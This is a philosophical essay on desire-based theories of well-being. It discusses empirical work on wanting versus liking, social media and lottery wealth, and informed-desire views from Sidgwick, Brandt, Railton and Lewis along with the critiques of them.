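The returned coats are better evidence of mistaken desires than the snacks. A customer who sends a coat back has changed her mind about that coat after seeing it, whereas the snack study showed only that the office workers' choices depended on their hunger. When the snacks arrived, Read and van Leeuwen let the workers choose again, and many who had asked for fruit switched to chocolate. The switch could equally mean that they had wrongly predicted what they would want or that they had chosen well a week earlier and then given in to temptation. On the actual-desire view, the chocolate is better for them, provided that nothing they want later counts against it, because it is what they want when the snack arrives.

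### Wanting without liking

The errors described so far are errors of prediction, which better information might correct. Research on the brain suggests that people can also strongly want something they don't expect to enjoy and don't enjoy when they get it. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "liking", the pleasure that something gives, from "wanting", the urge to get it, especially when a person or animal sees it or is reminded of it. The two usually occur together, but Berridge and his colleagues have shown that different brain systems produce them and that either can change without the other.

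Researchers measure liking in rats by watching the animals' faces. Rats lick their lips when they taste sugar, as human babies do, and gape when they taste something bitter. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward?* (1998), Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson described rats whose brains had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells. These rats would not look for food or eat it, and would have starved if the researchers had not fed them. But they licked their lips as much as other rats did when sugar water reached their tongues, so they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

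Wanting can also increase without any increase in pleasure. Berridge and Elliot Valenstein (1991) made rats eat eagerly by passing a current through electrodes in their brains. The rats' faces showed no more pleasure in the food than before, and if anything more disgust. In a later experiment, Robinson and Berridge (2013) taught rats that the appearance of a metal lever meant a squirt of water as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats hated it and kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats' bodies crave salt, a state they had never been in. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting and so could not have learned from experience to expect pleasure.

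The evidence from people is thinner but supports the same conclusion. Richard Lamb and colleagues (1991) studied a handful of former heroin users who could press a lever thousands of times to get injections. The men kept pressing for a dose of morphine so low that they reported feeling no effect, but stopped when the injection was only salt water. Marco Leyton and colleagues (2005) gave cocaine users a drink that reduces how much dopamine the brain can make. The users craved cocaine less, but it felt just as good when they took it. Some patients who take dopamine drugs for Parkinson's disease begin to gamble compulsively or take far more of the medicine than they need. Using brain scans, Andrew Evans and colleagues (2006) linked the extra dopamine in such patients to how much they wanted the medicine, not to how much they liked it.

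All these studies of people were small, and most concerned addictive drugs. They do not show that wanting and liking often differ for things like a garden or a promotion. A rat's facial expression is also only indirect evidence of pleasure, though it changes as we would expect pleasure to when the animal is hungry, full or sick.

Lamb's volunteers are close to a real case of Parfit's imaginary addict, whose drug brings no pleasure. It is hard to tell whether Berridge's "wanting" passes Heathwood's test of genuine attraction. It involves more than the bare disposition to turn on radios that Quinn's man has, because the object seizes the person's attention and draws him toward it. But the person may see nothing good in the object. If this pull counts as attraction, Heathwood has to say that the injections, considered in themselves, benefited the men. If it doesn't, attraction seems to require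 some liking, or some expectation of liking, which moves the desire theory closer to hedonism.

The distinction also means that better information will not always change what people want. A man who craves a cigarette may predict exactly how little he will enjoy it and still want it. He has made no forecasting error that information could correct.

### Choosing something other than happiness

People sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy, even without a craving. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Daniel Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Miles Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones put imaginary choices to 2,699 people, including patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, students at Cornell University and a national telephone sample of Americans. In one scenario, a job paying $80,000 a year leaves time for seven and a half hours of sleep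 a night, and a job paying $140,000 leaves time for only six. People said which job would make them happier and which they would choose.

The two answers agreed about 83% of the time. The mismatches leaned in particular directions, so careless answers would explain only some of them. For example, more people chose the better-paid job than thought it would make them happier. The economists also asked how each option would affect other parts of life. Even after allowing for predicted happiness, they found that people were more likely to choose an option they thought would give them a greater sense of purpose, more control over their lives, a happier family or higher social status.

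The choices were imaginary, and people may describe themselves as more high-minded or ambitious than they are. But the result is hard to explain if everyone wants only to feel good. Someone who knowingly picks the less happy option is either weak-willed or wants something besides happiness, and neither is a forecasting error. The respondents' concern for purpose and their families suggests that many of them wanted other things.

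### Leaving Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Hunt Allcott, Luca Braghieri, Sarah Eichmeyer and Matthew Gentzkow, tests whether people would be happier without something they want, in this case Facebook. The researchers asked American users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was about $100. Among the users who would accept $102 or less, they paid a randomly chosen group $102 to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, and compared that group with the rest.

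Those who left Facebook gained about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family and some watching television alone. Their well-being, on an index that included happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety and depression, rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move a person in the middle of the range past about 4 in every 100 others. They also knew less about the news. After the experiment, they used Facebook less than before and wanted somewhat less money to leave it for another four weeks. About four-fifths agreed that the break had been good for them. In a larger experiment before the 2020 election, Allcott and many colleagues studied more than 35,000 users and found smaller improvements in emotional state, of 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

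The study does not establish that people were demanding $100 to give up something that made them worse off. The price they asked for fell after the break, which suggests that some of them had overvalued Facebook, but it stayed well above zero even though they now knew what four weeks without it were like. They may have been willing to give up a little happiness for news of their friends or the election, or they may have been responding to a pull like the one Berridge describes. Allcott and colleagues measured how much people wanted Facebook and how they felt without it, which is not enough to distinguish these explanations. The main comparison also included only users willing to leave for about $100, so the results might differ for people who depend on Facebook more.

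### Winning the lottery

Some people get what they want and are better off for it many years later. Money is a good test because many people want it and lotteries distribute it at random. In the study that made lottery winners famous in psychology, Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman (1978) interviewed 22 winners of large prizes in Illinois and found no statistically reliable evidence that they were happier than 22 of their neighbours. With so few people, the study could have detected only a very large effect.

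Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini used a much larger sample in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). They surveyed more than 3,000 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after a draw and compared people who had the same chance of winning but won different amounts. Those who had won more were more satisfied with their lives, and the effect had not faded after more than a decade. It was modest, at about 0.04 standard deviations for every $100,000, and much of it seemed to come from winners' satisfaction with their finances. The effects on happiness and mental health were significantly smaller.

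This is evidence against the idea that people always get used to what they have and end up where they started. It also shows how much the conclusion depends on the question. The winners were more satisfied with their lives as a whole, but a researcher who asked them only how happy they felt might have concluded that the money had done them little good, and that anyone who longs to win a lottery is making a mistake.

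### When a wrong forecast shows a mistaken desire

Suppose an assistant professor expects tenure to bring her happiness to 5.90 on the seven-point scale, but it reaches only 5.24, as in the Texas study. Her forecast was wrong, but whether she was wrong to want tenure depends on why she wanted it. If she wanted it to be happier, she overestimated how much it would help, and she might have done better to take an easier job in another city. If she wanted it so that she could spend ten years on a difficult book without fear of dismissal, she has what she wanted, and her happiness score doesn't show that she was wrong to want it.

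A wrong forecast therefore shows that a desire was mistaken only if the feeling was what the person wanted. A desire theorist who assumed this in every case would end up close to hedonism, and the answers that Benjamin and his colleagues collected suggest that the assumption is often false. She has to ask how much of each desire was a desire for a feeling.

Desires often depend largely on expected enjoyment. The man at the party wants the third drink mainly because he expects to enjoy it, so it matters if he overestimates the enjoyment or underestimates the hangover. People buy cars and holidays partly for pleasure and partly for other reasons, such as getting to work or showing the children the sea. An error about the pleasure undermines only the part of the desire that depends on it. If a buyer's desire for a car has strength 8, and 5 of that depends on pleasure that he has overestimated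 by a third, correcting the error would reduce the 5 to 3.75 and the total to 6.75. He might still prefer the car to anything else he could afford.

No experiment described above measured this division. Researchers asked people what they expected to feel and what they did feel, but hardly ever asked whether they would have wanted the thing less had they known how they would feel. One could test this by showing the professor the Texas figures before she applied. If she still wanted tenure as much as ever, her forecasting error would not be a reason to call her desire mistaken, though she might be wrong about something other than her feelings, such as how much time tenured professors have to write books.

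## Correcting desires with full information

Showing the professor the Texas figures would correct one possible mistake behind her wish for tenure. Supporters of the informed-desire view would correct all such mistakes at once by asking what she would want if she knew everything relevant to the choice and could picture it vividly. No one will ever be in that position, so they have to describe an imaginary person whose desires determine what is good for the real one. Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, Peter Railton and David Lewis described that person differently, and each description has its own difficulties.

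### Sidgwick's final formula

Sidgwick's perfect forecast covered only what it would be like to have what one wants. A man can forecast the taste of champagne perfectly and still choose badly if he leaves out how he will feel afterwards. Sidgwick therefore looked for a second formula, for what is good for a person on the whole, that included all the effects.

Sidgwick's final formula defines a man's good on the whole as what he would now desire and seek if he accurately foresaw, and adequately imagined, all the consequences of all the courses open to him. Sidgwick thought it insufficient for the man to foresee only the consequences of the course he sought. Someone like his contented pig, who never regrets the worse life he has settled into, might see nothing to object to in that course. Under the final formula, the man compares the better life with the worse one before either has changed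 him.

Sidgwick claimed that this formula contains no judgment of value. The formula describes an ideal, since nobody foresees so much, but he thought we could explain the ideal entirely "in terms of fact, actual or hypothetical". If he was right, naturalists can use it, because we can work out what a person with such foresight would want without first knowing what is good.

The word "adequately" need not hide a judgment of value, since it could simply mean "as vividly as the experience itself would be". A bigger difficulty is that a man can imagine his future adequately and not care much about it. Suppose the man at the party pictures Saturday perfectly, including his headache and his daughter's disappointment, but cares only a quarter as much about tomorrow as about tonight. His desire for the drink has strength 3. His wishes for Saturday will have a combined strength of 8 when the day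 comes, but tonight their strength is only 8 × ¼ = 2. He takes the drink knowing exactly what will follow, and by the final formula the drink is good for him on the whole.

Sidgwick also held that a rational person does not care more about one moment of his conscious life than another merely because of when it occurs. That would restore the 8 and count against the drink. But this is a rule about how much to care, and foresight alone does not provide it. In the end Sidgwick preferred another reading, which he thought closer to common sense. On this reading, my good on the whole is what I would practically desire if my desires were in harmony with reason and I considered only my own life. This gives a more plausible answer about the drink, but it brings back the dictates of reason that the first formula avoided. Naturalists can accept it only if they can also explain those dictates in terms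 of facts.

### Brandt's repeated exposure

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Brandt proposed a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as he can, at the moments when they bear on what he wants. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it would survive this process or if the process would produce it. Only the facts may influence the person's desires, so nobody may add praise or rewards, or tell him what he ought to want.

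Repetition matters because Brandt thought people acquire many desires by association, and that learning the truth once does not undo an association. A woman who was bitten by a dog at age four may know that her neighbour's spaniel is harmless and still cross the road to avoid it. Her aversion may fade if she reminds herself of this every time she sees the dog. Someone who grew up poor may want far more money than he has any use for, until he has reminded himself often enough that he is in no danger of going hungry.

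Brandt asked only for information available at the time, from the science of the day and public evidence. This makes the procedure feasible for real people, but it leaves shared ignorance uncorrected. A smoker in 1920 could have completed the procedure and kept his desire to smoke, because no scientist had yet shown that smoking causes lung cancer.

Thinking about a fact can also change a desire without correcting any mistake in it. Most people who enjoy kissing know in a general way that it transfers bacteria. If they vividly pictured the bacteria whenever they wanted to kiss someone, some of them would probably stop wanting to, but it is hard to believe they had been wrong to want it. Brandt could not dismiss the bacteria as irrelevant, because he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire.

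Other desires may be too deeply rooted to change. If the woman's fear of dogs survived any amount of reflection, Brandt would have to call it rational. He accepted results like this because, in his view, facts and logic had then influenced the desire as much as they could. His position is consistent, but it means that "rational" describes only how a desire responds to reflection, and her fear would count as rational even though it was as unfounded as before.

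### Railton's better-informed adviser

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, drew on Brandt's work but expected Brandt to find much of the result wrong-headed. He compares being attractive to someone with tasting sweet to someone. Sugar tastes sweet because of facts about the sugar, the taster and the circumstances. Similarly, some set of facts explains why a person wants what he wants, and Railton calls such a set the "reduction basis" of the desire. But people's desires often reflect ignorance or confusion, so the facts behind them are not enough to make a thing good. Railton corrects for this in four steps:

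1. Take an actual person, A, with the desires and beliefs that A has now.
2. Imagine A-plus, who is A with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and no faults in reasoning about means to ends.
3. Ask A-plus what he would want A to want, supposing that A-plus were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances.
4. Identify the facts about A and his circumstances that A-plus would rely on in answering. These facts give A what Railton calls an objective interest, and a thing is good for A if and only if it would satisfy one.

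Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels miserable while travelling abroad. He wants to settle his stomach and craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would worsen both the dehydration and the stomach trouble, whereas plenty of clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus also knows how unappealing Lonnie would find the fluids, but would still want him to want them instead of milk, or at least to act as if he did. Clear fluids are therefore good for Lonnie, though he has no desire for them.

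Railton asks what A-plus wants for A, not what A-plus wants for himself, because becoming A-plus changes what a person needs. Lonnie-Plus has no use for a doctor's advice, since he already knows what a doctor could tell him, but Lonnie would be better off wanting it. Tastes raise a similar problem. Someone who had tried every wine might want only the finest for himself, while knowing that his ordinary self could not tell it from a cheap one and would rather have the money. If we looked at what the informed person wanted for himself, we would wrongly conclude that medical advice is useless to Lonnie and that the expensive bottle is good for the ordinary drinker.

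The adviser form does not remove every such effect. Railton concedes that A-plus may be psychologically unable to set aside his own situation when he thinks about A's. In that case, giving A the information would disturb the interests it was supposed to reveal. Railton compares this to ordinary surveys, where asking people about their preferences can alter their answers. He thinks this is a reason to be cautious about saying what people's interests are, but not to doubt that they have any.

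A-plus can also rank things. He might think the milk's taste of home would do Lonnie some good but still want him to drink the fluids. The milk is then *a* good for Lonnie but not *the* good for him. If A-plus would be equally happy with several different sets of wants for A, each of them is best for A, and Railton doesn't see this as a problem.

With the fourth step, Railton no longer holds that things are good because someone desires them, even someone ideal. He says the fluids are good for Lonnie because of his dehydration, constitution, tastes and so on, not because Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want them. He compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows all the relevant laws and gives a one-in-five chance that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate. Facts about the uranium explain the physicist's judgment, which has no effect on the uranium. Similarly, Railton holds that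 certain facts make things good, and that we can identify those facts by asking what an ideal adviser would want.

Railton still has to explain why Lonnie should care what his better-informed self would want him to want. People who wonder whether something they want is really good for them usually suspect that they know too little, or that one striking feature of it has carried them away. Railton thinks that if Lonnie became vividly convinced that his better-informed self would not want him to want milk, he would feel this as a reason against drinking it, even if he still craved it. Reason and logic may not require this reaction, but Railton is content to call it a fact of psychology, the kind of fact on which he wants to build a theory of value.

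### Lewis's full imaginative acquaintance

In 1989 Lewis first presented his definition of values as whatever people would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing a thing to mean desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to mean the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it, that is, having imagined as fully and accurately as anyone can what it would be like.

Sobel points out that Lewis did not require his ideal person to know every truth. To judge whether drinking milk is a good idea, Lonnie would have to imagine accurately how it would taste and how he would feel for the rest of the day, but he would not have to know any chemistry. Lewis thought that people already follow roughly this procedure. Someone who isn't sure whether she would like living in a remote village might picture a wet Tuesday there in February. If she still wants to move after that, she will trust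 the desire more.

Unlike Railton, Lewis was defining what is valuable, not only what is good for one person. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis describing his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". Nolan explains that, in broad outline, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. People can still be wrong about value, because they often fail to imagine things properly or misjudge what they would want to want.

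A critic may ask whether cruelty would be valuable if people had a different psychology and wanted to want it. Lewis answered that his theory does not quite imply this, but that it "comes too close for comfort". One way to avoid the implication, which Pigden adopts, is to read the definition as referring to people as they actually are. If a pill made everyone want to want cruelty, cruelty would still not be a value in our sense, because our sense refers to the dispositions we have now. But people who had taken the pill could adopt the same definition, and they would be right to call cruelty a value in their sense. Nothing in the theory makes our sense better than theirs, except by our own standards.

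Lewis knew that he was defending the kind of definition Moore had attacked. Someone who was present told Pigden that Lewis joked beforehand, "I am the person Moore warned you against," though Lewis did not remember saying it. He answered that a definition can be correct without being obvious. He asked people who thought they could imagine ideal human beings valuing something bad to fill in the details, by naming a particular thing that people would want to want after imagining it fully and that still would not be valuable. Pigden mentions Martin Luther, who thought human desires too corrupt to guide anything, and the giant king in *Gulliver's Travels*, who calls Gulliver's countrymen odious vermin, but general abuse of this kind does not provide such an example. Many people want to dominate others, but they do not necessarily want to want it, and perhaps they would not if they imagined it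 properly.

This is a reasonable demand, but it helps Lewis only if we can tell what people would want to want under ideal conditions without first deciding what is good. If we assume that ideal people would not want to dominate anyone because domination is bad, our reasoning is circular, since Lewis meant to define value by what those people desire.

### Why correct desires at all

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch questioned the whole project of correcting desires with an example that Sobel retells. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch has a good battery and clean works, because the time does not depend on your watch. If your watch's reading determined the time, it would always be right, and you would have no reason to repair it. Enoch argued that philosophers who ground value in desire face a similar problem. If a person's desires make things good for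 her, it is unclear why anyone should improve them first. Improving them would make sense if they only helped her find out what is good, but then something else would make it good.

Counting informed desires gives more believable results, and Enoch was willing to grant this for the sake of argument. But a theorist who starts with actual desires and replaces them with informed ones because they give the wrong answers seems to be adjusting the theory to fit answers she already had. Enoch was not persuaded by Lewis's appeal to ordinary practice either. He thought that people who picture a life in the village before choosing it are best understood as trying to discover a value that is already there, even if they are wrong to believe in such values. He allowed an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise our idea of value. This is a large exception, since Sobel lists Brandt, Railton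 and Lewis among those who offered their proposals as revisions.

Sobel thinks that a better answer was already available. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and does not know that they are incompatible and would be unhappy. She is attracted to the marriage as she falsely imagines it. If she understood what it would be like and still wanted it, she would want that marriage as it really is. On Sobel's view, anyone who thinks that getting what we want benefits us already has a reason to ask whether a desire is really for its object, and we find out by getting accurate information.

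Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers have the person rinse her mouth between samples, vary the order and make sure toothpaste isn't spoiling the first one. They can do this without knowing which flavour she is tasting, so they are not steering her towards an answer. They are only trying to make clear to her what each flavour tastes like. Sobel also doubts that philosophers chose full information to get the answers they wanted, since it is hard to know what a fully informed person would want.

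Sobel's reply works well for the sweetheart, but Lonnie's mistake is different. He knows what milk tastes like but is wrong about what it will do to him. Sobel could answer that Lonnie should picture the option as drinking milk while dehydrated, with all its effects. But nobody foresees all the effects of anything, so by this standard hardly any of our desires are really for their objects.

The reply also gives a better explanation of why some desires should not count than of why merely possible desires should. A person who has never tasted pineapple has no desire for it, so there is no false picture to correct. Sobel answers that a food can suit someone who doesn't yet want it, which is why parents tell their children to try things and travellers ask local people where to eat. But a traveller who asks about restaurants already wants a good dinner, and local knowledge helps her get one.

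Sobel discusses a theory by Donald Hubin that counts only the intrinsic desires people actually have and uses information to find the means of satisfying them. Sobel grants that it might give results as good as the informed-desire view's. Enoch also rejected it, because he wanted a reason for favoring intrinsic desires over the rest. He thought that anyone who grounds value in desire should start by counting every actual desire, so that a person's good stays connected with the person. Sobel's best point against Enoch is that some of our actual desires feel alien to us. If a person's good should not be foreign to her, it is odd to count the cravings she disowns and leave out what she would want if she understood her situation.

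Enoch still disagreed in his reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, which again discusses how these philosophers rarely count all our actual responses. After this exchange, Sobel has a good reason to set aside desires that depend on false beliefs about their objects, but he has not proved that we must also count desires nobody has.

Railton can respond differently, because he can accept the comparison with the watch. In his theory, certain facts about Lonnie and his circumstances make the fluids good for him, and we can identify those facts by asking what Lonnie-Plus would want. Improving Lonnie's knowledge therefore has the same purpose as improving the watch. The drawback is that desire alone no longer makes anything good, although facts about what would attract Lonnie are among the facts that do.

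### David and the music festival

Lonnie's case is easy partly because everyone assumes that he wants to feel well. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asks how the theory works for things that are good in themselves and that not everyone cares about. David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, though there is only boring news. He does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Let us suppose that listening to music is good in itself for David, so that David-Plus would want him to want to go. Zhuang asks how we could tell this, and argues that every answer harms Railton's theory:

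- Perhaps we cannot tell. Then only David-Plus knows, and what is good for David seems to come down to what David thinks is good for him, which makes the definition circular.
- Perhaps we can tell because David already loves music. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, whereas Railton wanted it to be independent of people's opinions. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music and would love it.
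- Perhaps we can tell because David would love music if he were fully informed. But the real David may feel nothing when he hears it, and then it is hard to see why David-Plus's enthusiasm should give him any reason to go.

The first argument rests on a confusion between what we know and what is true. There may be a fact about what David-Plus would want even if nobody can say what it is, just as uranium decayed at a definite rate before anyone could measure it. Zhuang anticipates this objection and replies that the theory still rests on an unexplained personal desire. That is true, but it makes the definition circular only if wanting something means thinking it good, which Railton does not assume.

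The second argument depends on what "independent" means. Railton requires a person's good to be independent of whether anybody believes, or thinks they have reason to believe, that it exists. He does not require it to be independent of the person's psychology, and he lists Lonnie's existing tastes among the facts that ground his interests. David's love of music is a fact about him even if he has never noticed it, and so is a disposition to love music he has never had a chance to hear.

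Zhuang's third argument is stronger, but Railton designed the adviser form for cases like this. David-Plus chooses for David as he actually is, and he knows how David would react to the festival. If David would feel nothing there and never learn to enjoy it, David-Plus has no evident reason to want him to go. If David would come to love it by the second evening, it is much less strange to say that going would be good for him. The argument does succeed against theories that simply adopt the informed person's tastes.

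Zhuang's question about knowledge remains even if the trilemma does not refute Railton. Zhuang says that we think we know what Lonnie-Plus would want only because we share Lonnie's interest in being healthy. That seems right, because once we assume that Lonnie wants to feel better, we can learn the rest from a medical textbook, and Lonnie-Plus adds little. He would be more useful in David's case, where we do not know the answer, but we have no way to consult him.

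Railton suggests some ways to approximate A-plus. We can often predict how one new belief would change what someone wants, and a long series of such predictions might lead all the way to A-plus. But this works only if the order in which a person learns things makes no difference in the end, which Railton admits is "a big 'if'". If the order matters, there may be no single A-plus to consult.

### Desires that survive all the facts

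Even a fully informed person might want something that seems worthless. John Rawls described a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls accepted that a good life for this man would center on counting grass.

Rawls first considered that the man might be neurotic, and count grass because he learned early in life to fear other people's company. If he could overcome the fear and would then enjoy his friends more than his lawns, a fully informed adviser would want him to want something else. To rule this out, Rawls stipulated that the man's nature is to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, and that there is no feasible way to change him. Rawls's conclusion is then hard to resist. Friendship would bring the man no pleasure and he would miss the grass, though a critic could still insist that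 he would be better off with friends.

The case becomes harder for Rawls if the man could enjoy other things. Suppose he would get as much pleasure from teaching mathematics as from counting grass, has imagined both lives accurately, and prefers counting grass. Many people would still think he was wasting his life. The informed-desire view doesn't support that opinion, because he has made no mistake about the facts. Someone who thinks he is wasting his life must say either that he is overlooking a fact about value, which is not the sort of information the view allows, or, as theories that list goods do, that some activities benefit people more than others whatever they want. A supporter of the informed-desire view can reply that the critics are imagining how bored they would be, which is evidence only about them.

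Cruelty is worse, because someone else suffers. Full information may weaken some cruel desires. A man who enjoys humiliating his assistant, for example, might enjoy it less if he thought about what it is like for her. But a sadist wants his victim to suffer, and imagining the suffering more accurately might make it more attractive to him. Perry made a similar point when he wrote that the wolf is as intelligent as the sheep.

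Railton admits that some people may have objective interests in things we find wrong or repulsive. He thinks we should object to such things on moral or aesthetic grounds, by saying that cruelty is morally bad or that a tasteless pleasure has no aesthetic value, without claiming that they could never benefit anyone. He considers that claim wishful thinking, because some people might by nature need unappealing things to flourish. His position is coherent, and it is easier to accept about what is good for a sadist than about what is good without qualification. It also means that Railton needs a separate account of what is morally good, since correcting the sadist's beliefs would give him no reason to stop.

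Lewis cannot answer in the same way, because he was defining value in general. If "we" are human beings as a whole, he can say that cruelty is not a value, provided that most people would not want to want it after imagining it fully. The sadist is then an exception. But if "we" are only the speaker and people with similar dispositions, the sadist can call cruelty a value and be right in his own sense of the word. Lewis would have to hope that even sadists, after imagining cruelty fully, would wish they did not enjoy it. Some probably would, but the facts do not guarantee that all of them would.

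## When experience changes what a person wants

Rawls's grass counter and the sadist go on wanting the same things however much they learn. Other people make choices that change what they want, and then judge the results by their new desires. Parents, for example, usually come to love the child they have, and most do not wish they had stayed childless. Their lack of regret is weak evidence that they chose well, since they might have been just as content without children.

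### Gladness and regret after a choice

Sidgwick describes a contented pig who never regrets the life he has settled into, and remarks that people think him even worse off if nothing ever rouses him from it. We cannot use his contentment to defend the life he led, because that life produced it. But a good education also leaves people glad to have had it, so we cannot conclude that a desire is bad just because a choice produced it.

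Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, gives a simpler example. One evening he can go to a party or stay at home and read *King Lear*. He stays at home and never regrets it. If his lack of regret showed that staying at home was better, the same reasoning would have shown that the party was better had he gone, because he would never have regretted that either.

Regret can mislead in the same way. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, imagines someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries and prefer being married if she doesn't. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes a novelist, Cheragh, who could face the same problem. Writing her novel would raise her literary standards above what the novel achieves, so she would wish she hadn't written it. If she didn't write it, she would keep her present standards, know that the book would have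 met them, and wish she had written it.

Parfit's solution is to compare how strongly he would want each evening while having it. If he would be mildly glad to be at the party and very glad to be reading, reading gives him the better evening. This works well for evenings, but a choice can also change how strong a person's desires are. In *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, Heathwood imagines that a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you. A "complacency pill" will gradually make you want them all and stop missing your old life. You would then get far more of what you wanted than if you had stayed.

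Hardly anyone would agree to take the pill. Heathwood thinks the new life would still be better for you, but that you could rationally refuse it, because it may be rational to choose something other than what is best for you. His position is consistent, but it weakens one attraction of defining the good by desire, the idea that a person's good should appeal to her if she understands it. You understand the offer perfectly and it does not appeal to you, though it would if you took the pill.

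Sidgwick's remedy was to judge every option by what the person would want now, with all the consequences in view. You could then reject the billionaire's offer, and a man could reject the pig's life before it changed him. But this method relies on the present desires of whoever is choosing, and that person may be the ignorant one. Heathwood mentions someone who has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if she did. Foresight might change her mind, but it doesn't always help. Giang, another of Pettigrew's characters, values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time. He can foresee that he would enjoy joking with his friends but still doesn't value it. Likewise, if the contented pig is choosing, he can picture a life of study in every detail and want nothing in it.

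Pettigrew, who had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child, proposes a compromise, which is to take a weighted average of a person's values at different times. Aneri can become a conservation officer, which suits her present values, or a police officer, which would gradually change her values until the job suited her. Suppose the conservation job scores 8 by her present values, which it would not alter. The police job scores 3 by her present values and 9 by the values she would acquire. If the acquired values have weight *w*, the police job scores

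3(1 − *w*) + 9*w* = 3 + 6*w*

With equal weights this is 6, so she should choose conservation. She should choose the police job only if *w* is greater than 5/6. Aneri can use the average once she has the weights, but her desires may not determine what the weights should be. Today she might give more weight to her present values, and after ten years in the police she might give more to the values she has then.

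### A drug supplied for life

Parfit imagines a harmless drug to test how to add up desires that a choice creates. The drug brings no pleasure but makes you want another injection every morning. The desire becomes painful only if you leave it unsatisfied for an hour, which never happens because you always have enough of the drug. You would prefer not to be an addict, but the preference is mild because the worst you can expect is the nuisance of carrying supplies.

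Suppose the morning desire has strength 9 and your wish not to be an addict has strength 2 each day. A day of addiction scores 9 − 2 = 7, and a day without the drug scores 2. By this count, thirty years of addiction leave you nearly 55,000 points better off. Parfit finds it implausible that the drug benefits you at all. Perry's addict had other interests, such as his health, that counted against his craving, but Parfit's drug hardly interferes with anything else you want.

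Parfit rejects the idea of excluding every desire a person would prefer not to have, because someone in agony strongly desires to be rid of the pain and would prefer not to have that desire. If that desire didn't count, agony could not be bad for her. He suggests counting only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. For example, if you prefer a life without addiction, the daily cravings don't count again, because you already took them into account when you formed that preference.

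Heathwood argues that "global" is hard to define, since a person can consider a single morning's injection as a whole, and even the hope of becoming a philosopher is not about one's entire life. He also doubts that the case is possible. Parfit holds that a pleasure is an experience a person wants while having it, so by Parfit's own account a person who still wants the injection while receiving it is enjoying it. But Lamb's volunteers worked for doses of morphine that they said they could not feel, which suggests that people can strongly want a drug without enjoying it, though there were only a handful of volunteers.

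Heathwood's best reply is that global preferences can be as misguided as cravings. A severe religious upbringing might leave a person with a general preference against certain innocent pleasures that she still regularly enjoys. If only global preferences count, these pleasures do her no good, which is as hard to believe as the claim that the drug benefits the addict.

Parfit has another argument for counting only global preferences. He would prefer fifty superb years to an endless life containing a few small pleasures a day, yet if we add up satisfied desires, the endless life eventually has the higher total. Heathwood answers by imagining a series of lives between these two, each twice as long as the one before, with years 95 percent as good. At every step the longer life seems better, but after sixty steps a year is less than a twentieth as good as it was at the start. If Parfit prefers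 each life to the one before it and still prefers the first to the last, his preferences form a circle, and no ranking can satisfy them all.

Counting global preferences gives the right answer about the drug only because Parfit assumes that the addict goes on disapproving of his addiction. But after taking the complacency pill, you would approve of your new life as a whole, just as the contented pig may approve of his. Your global preferences would therefore depend on which life you had chosen.

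### Learning to want little

People can become content with little without taking a pill. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster called this adaptive preference formation, in which a person's preferences adjust to what is available. He distinguished it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might, because the fox does not notice the change. Unlike Sidgwick's prudent people, who suppress their wish for perfect health but still think health is good, the fox also changes his opinion of the grapes.

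On the actual-desire view, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he doesn't want. The economist Amartya Sen thought this a serious fault in any measure of well-being based on desire or contentment, because people who have long been poor or oppressed may learn to want only what they can realistically get. Sen cited a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were a particularly deprived group. The survey measured reported health, not desires, and some widows may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger, but an official who relied on their answers would still have sent help to the wrong people.

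Martha Nussbaum gave an example more directly about desire in *Women and Human Development* (2000). She described malnourished women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable supply of clean water. They did not think of themselves as malnourished and did not protest. After a government programme told them about other ways of living, they began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The informed-desire view explains this well, because learning about other ways of living changed what the women wanted. An actual-desire theorist can point to the benefit of satisfying the new demands, but has more trouble explaining what the women lacked beforehand.

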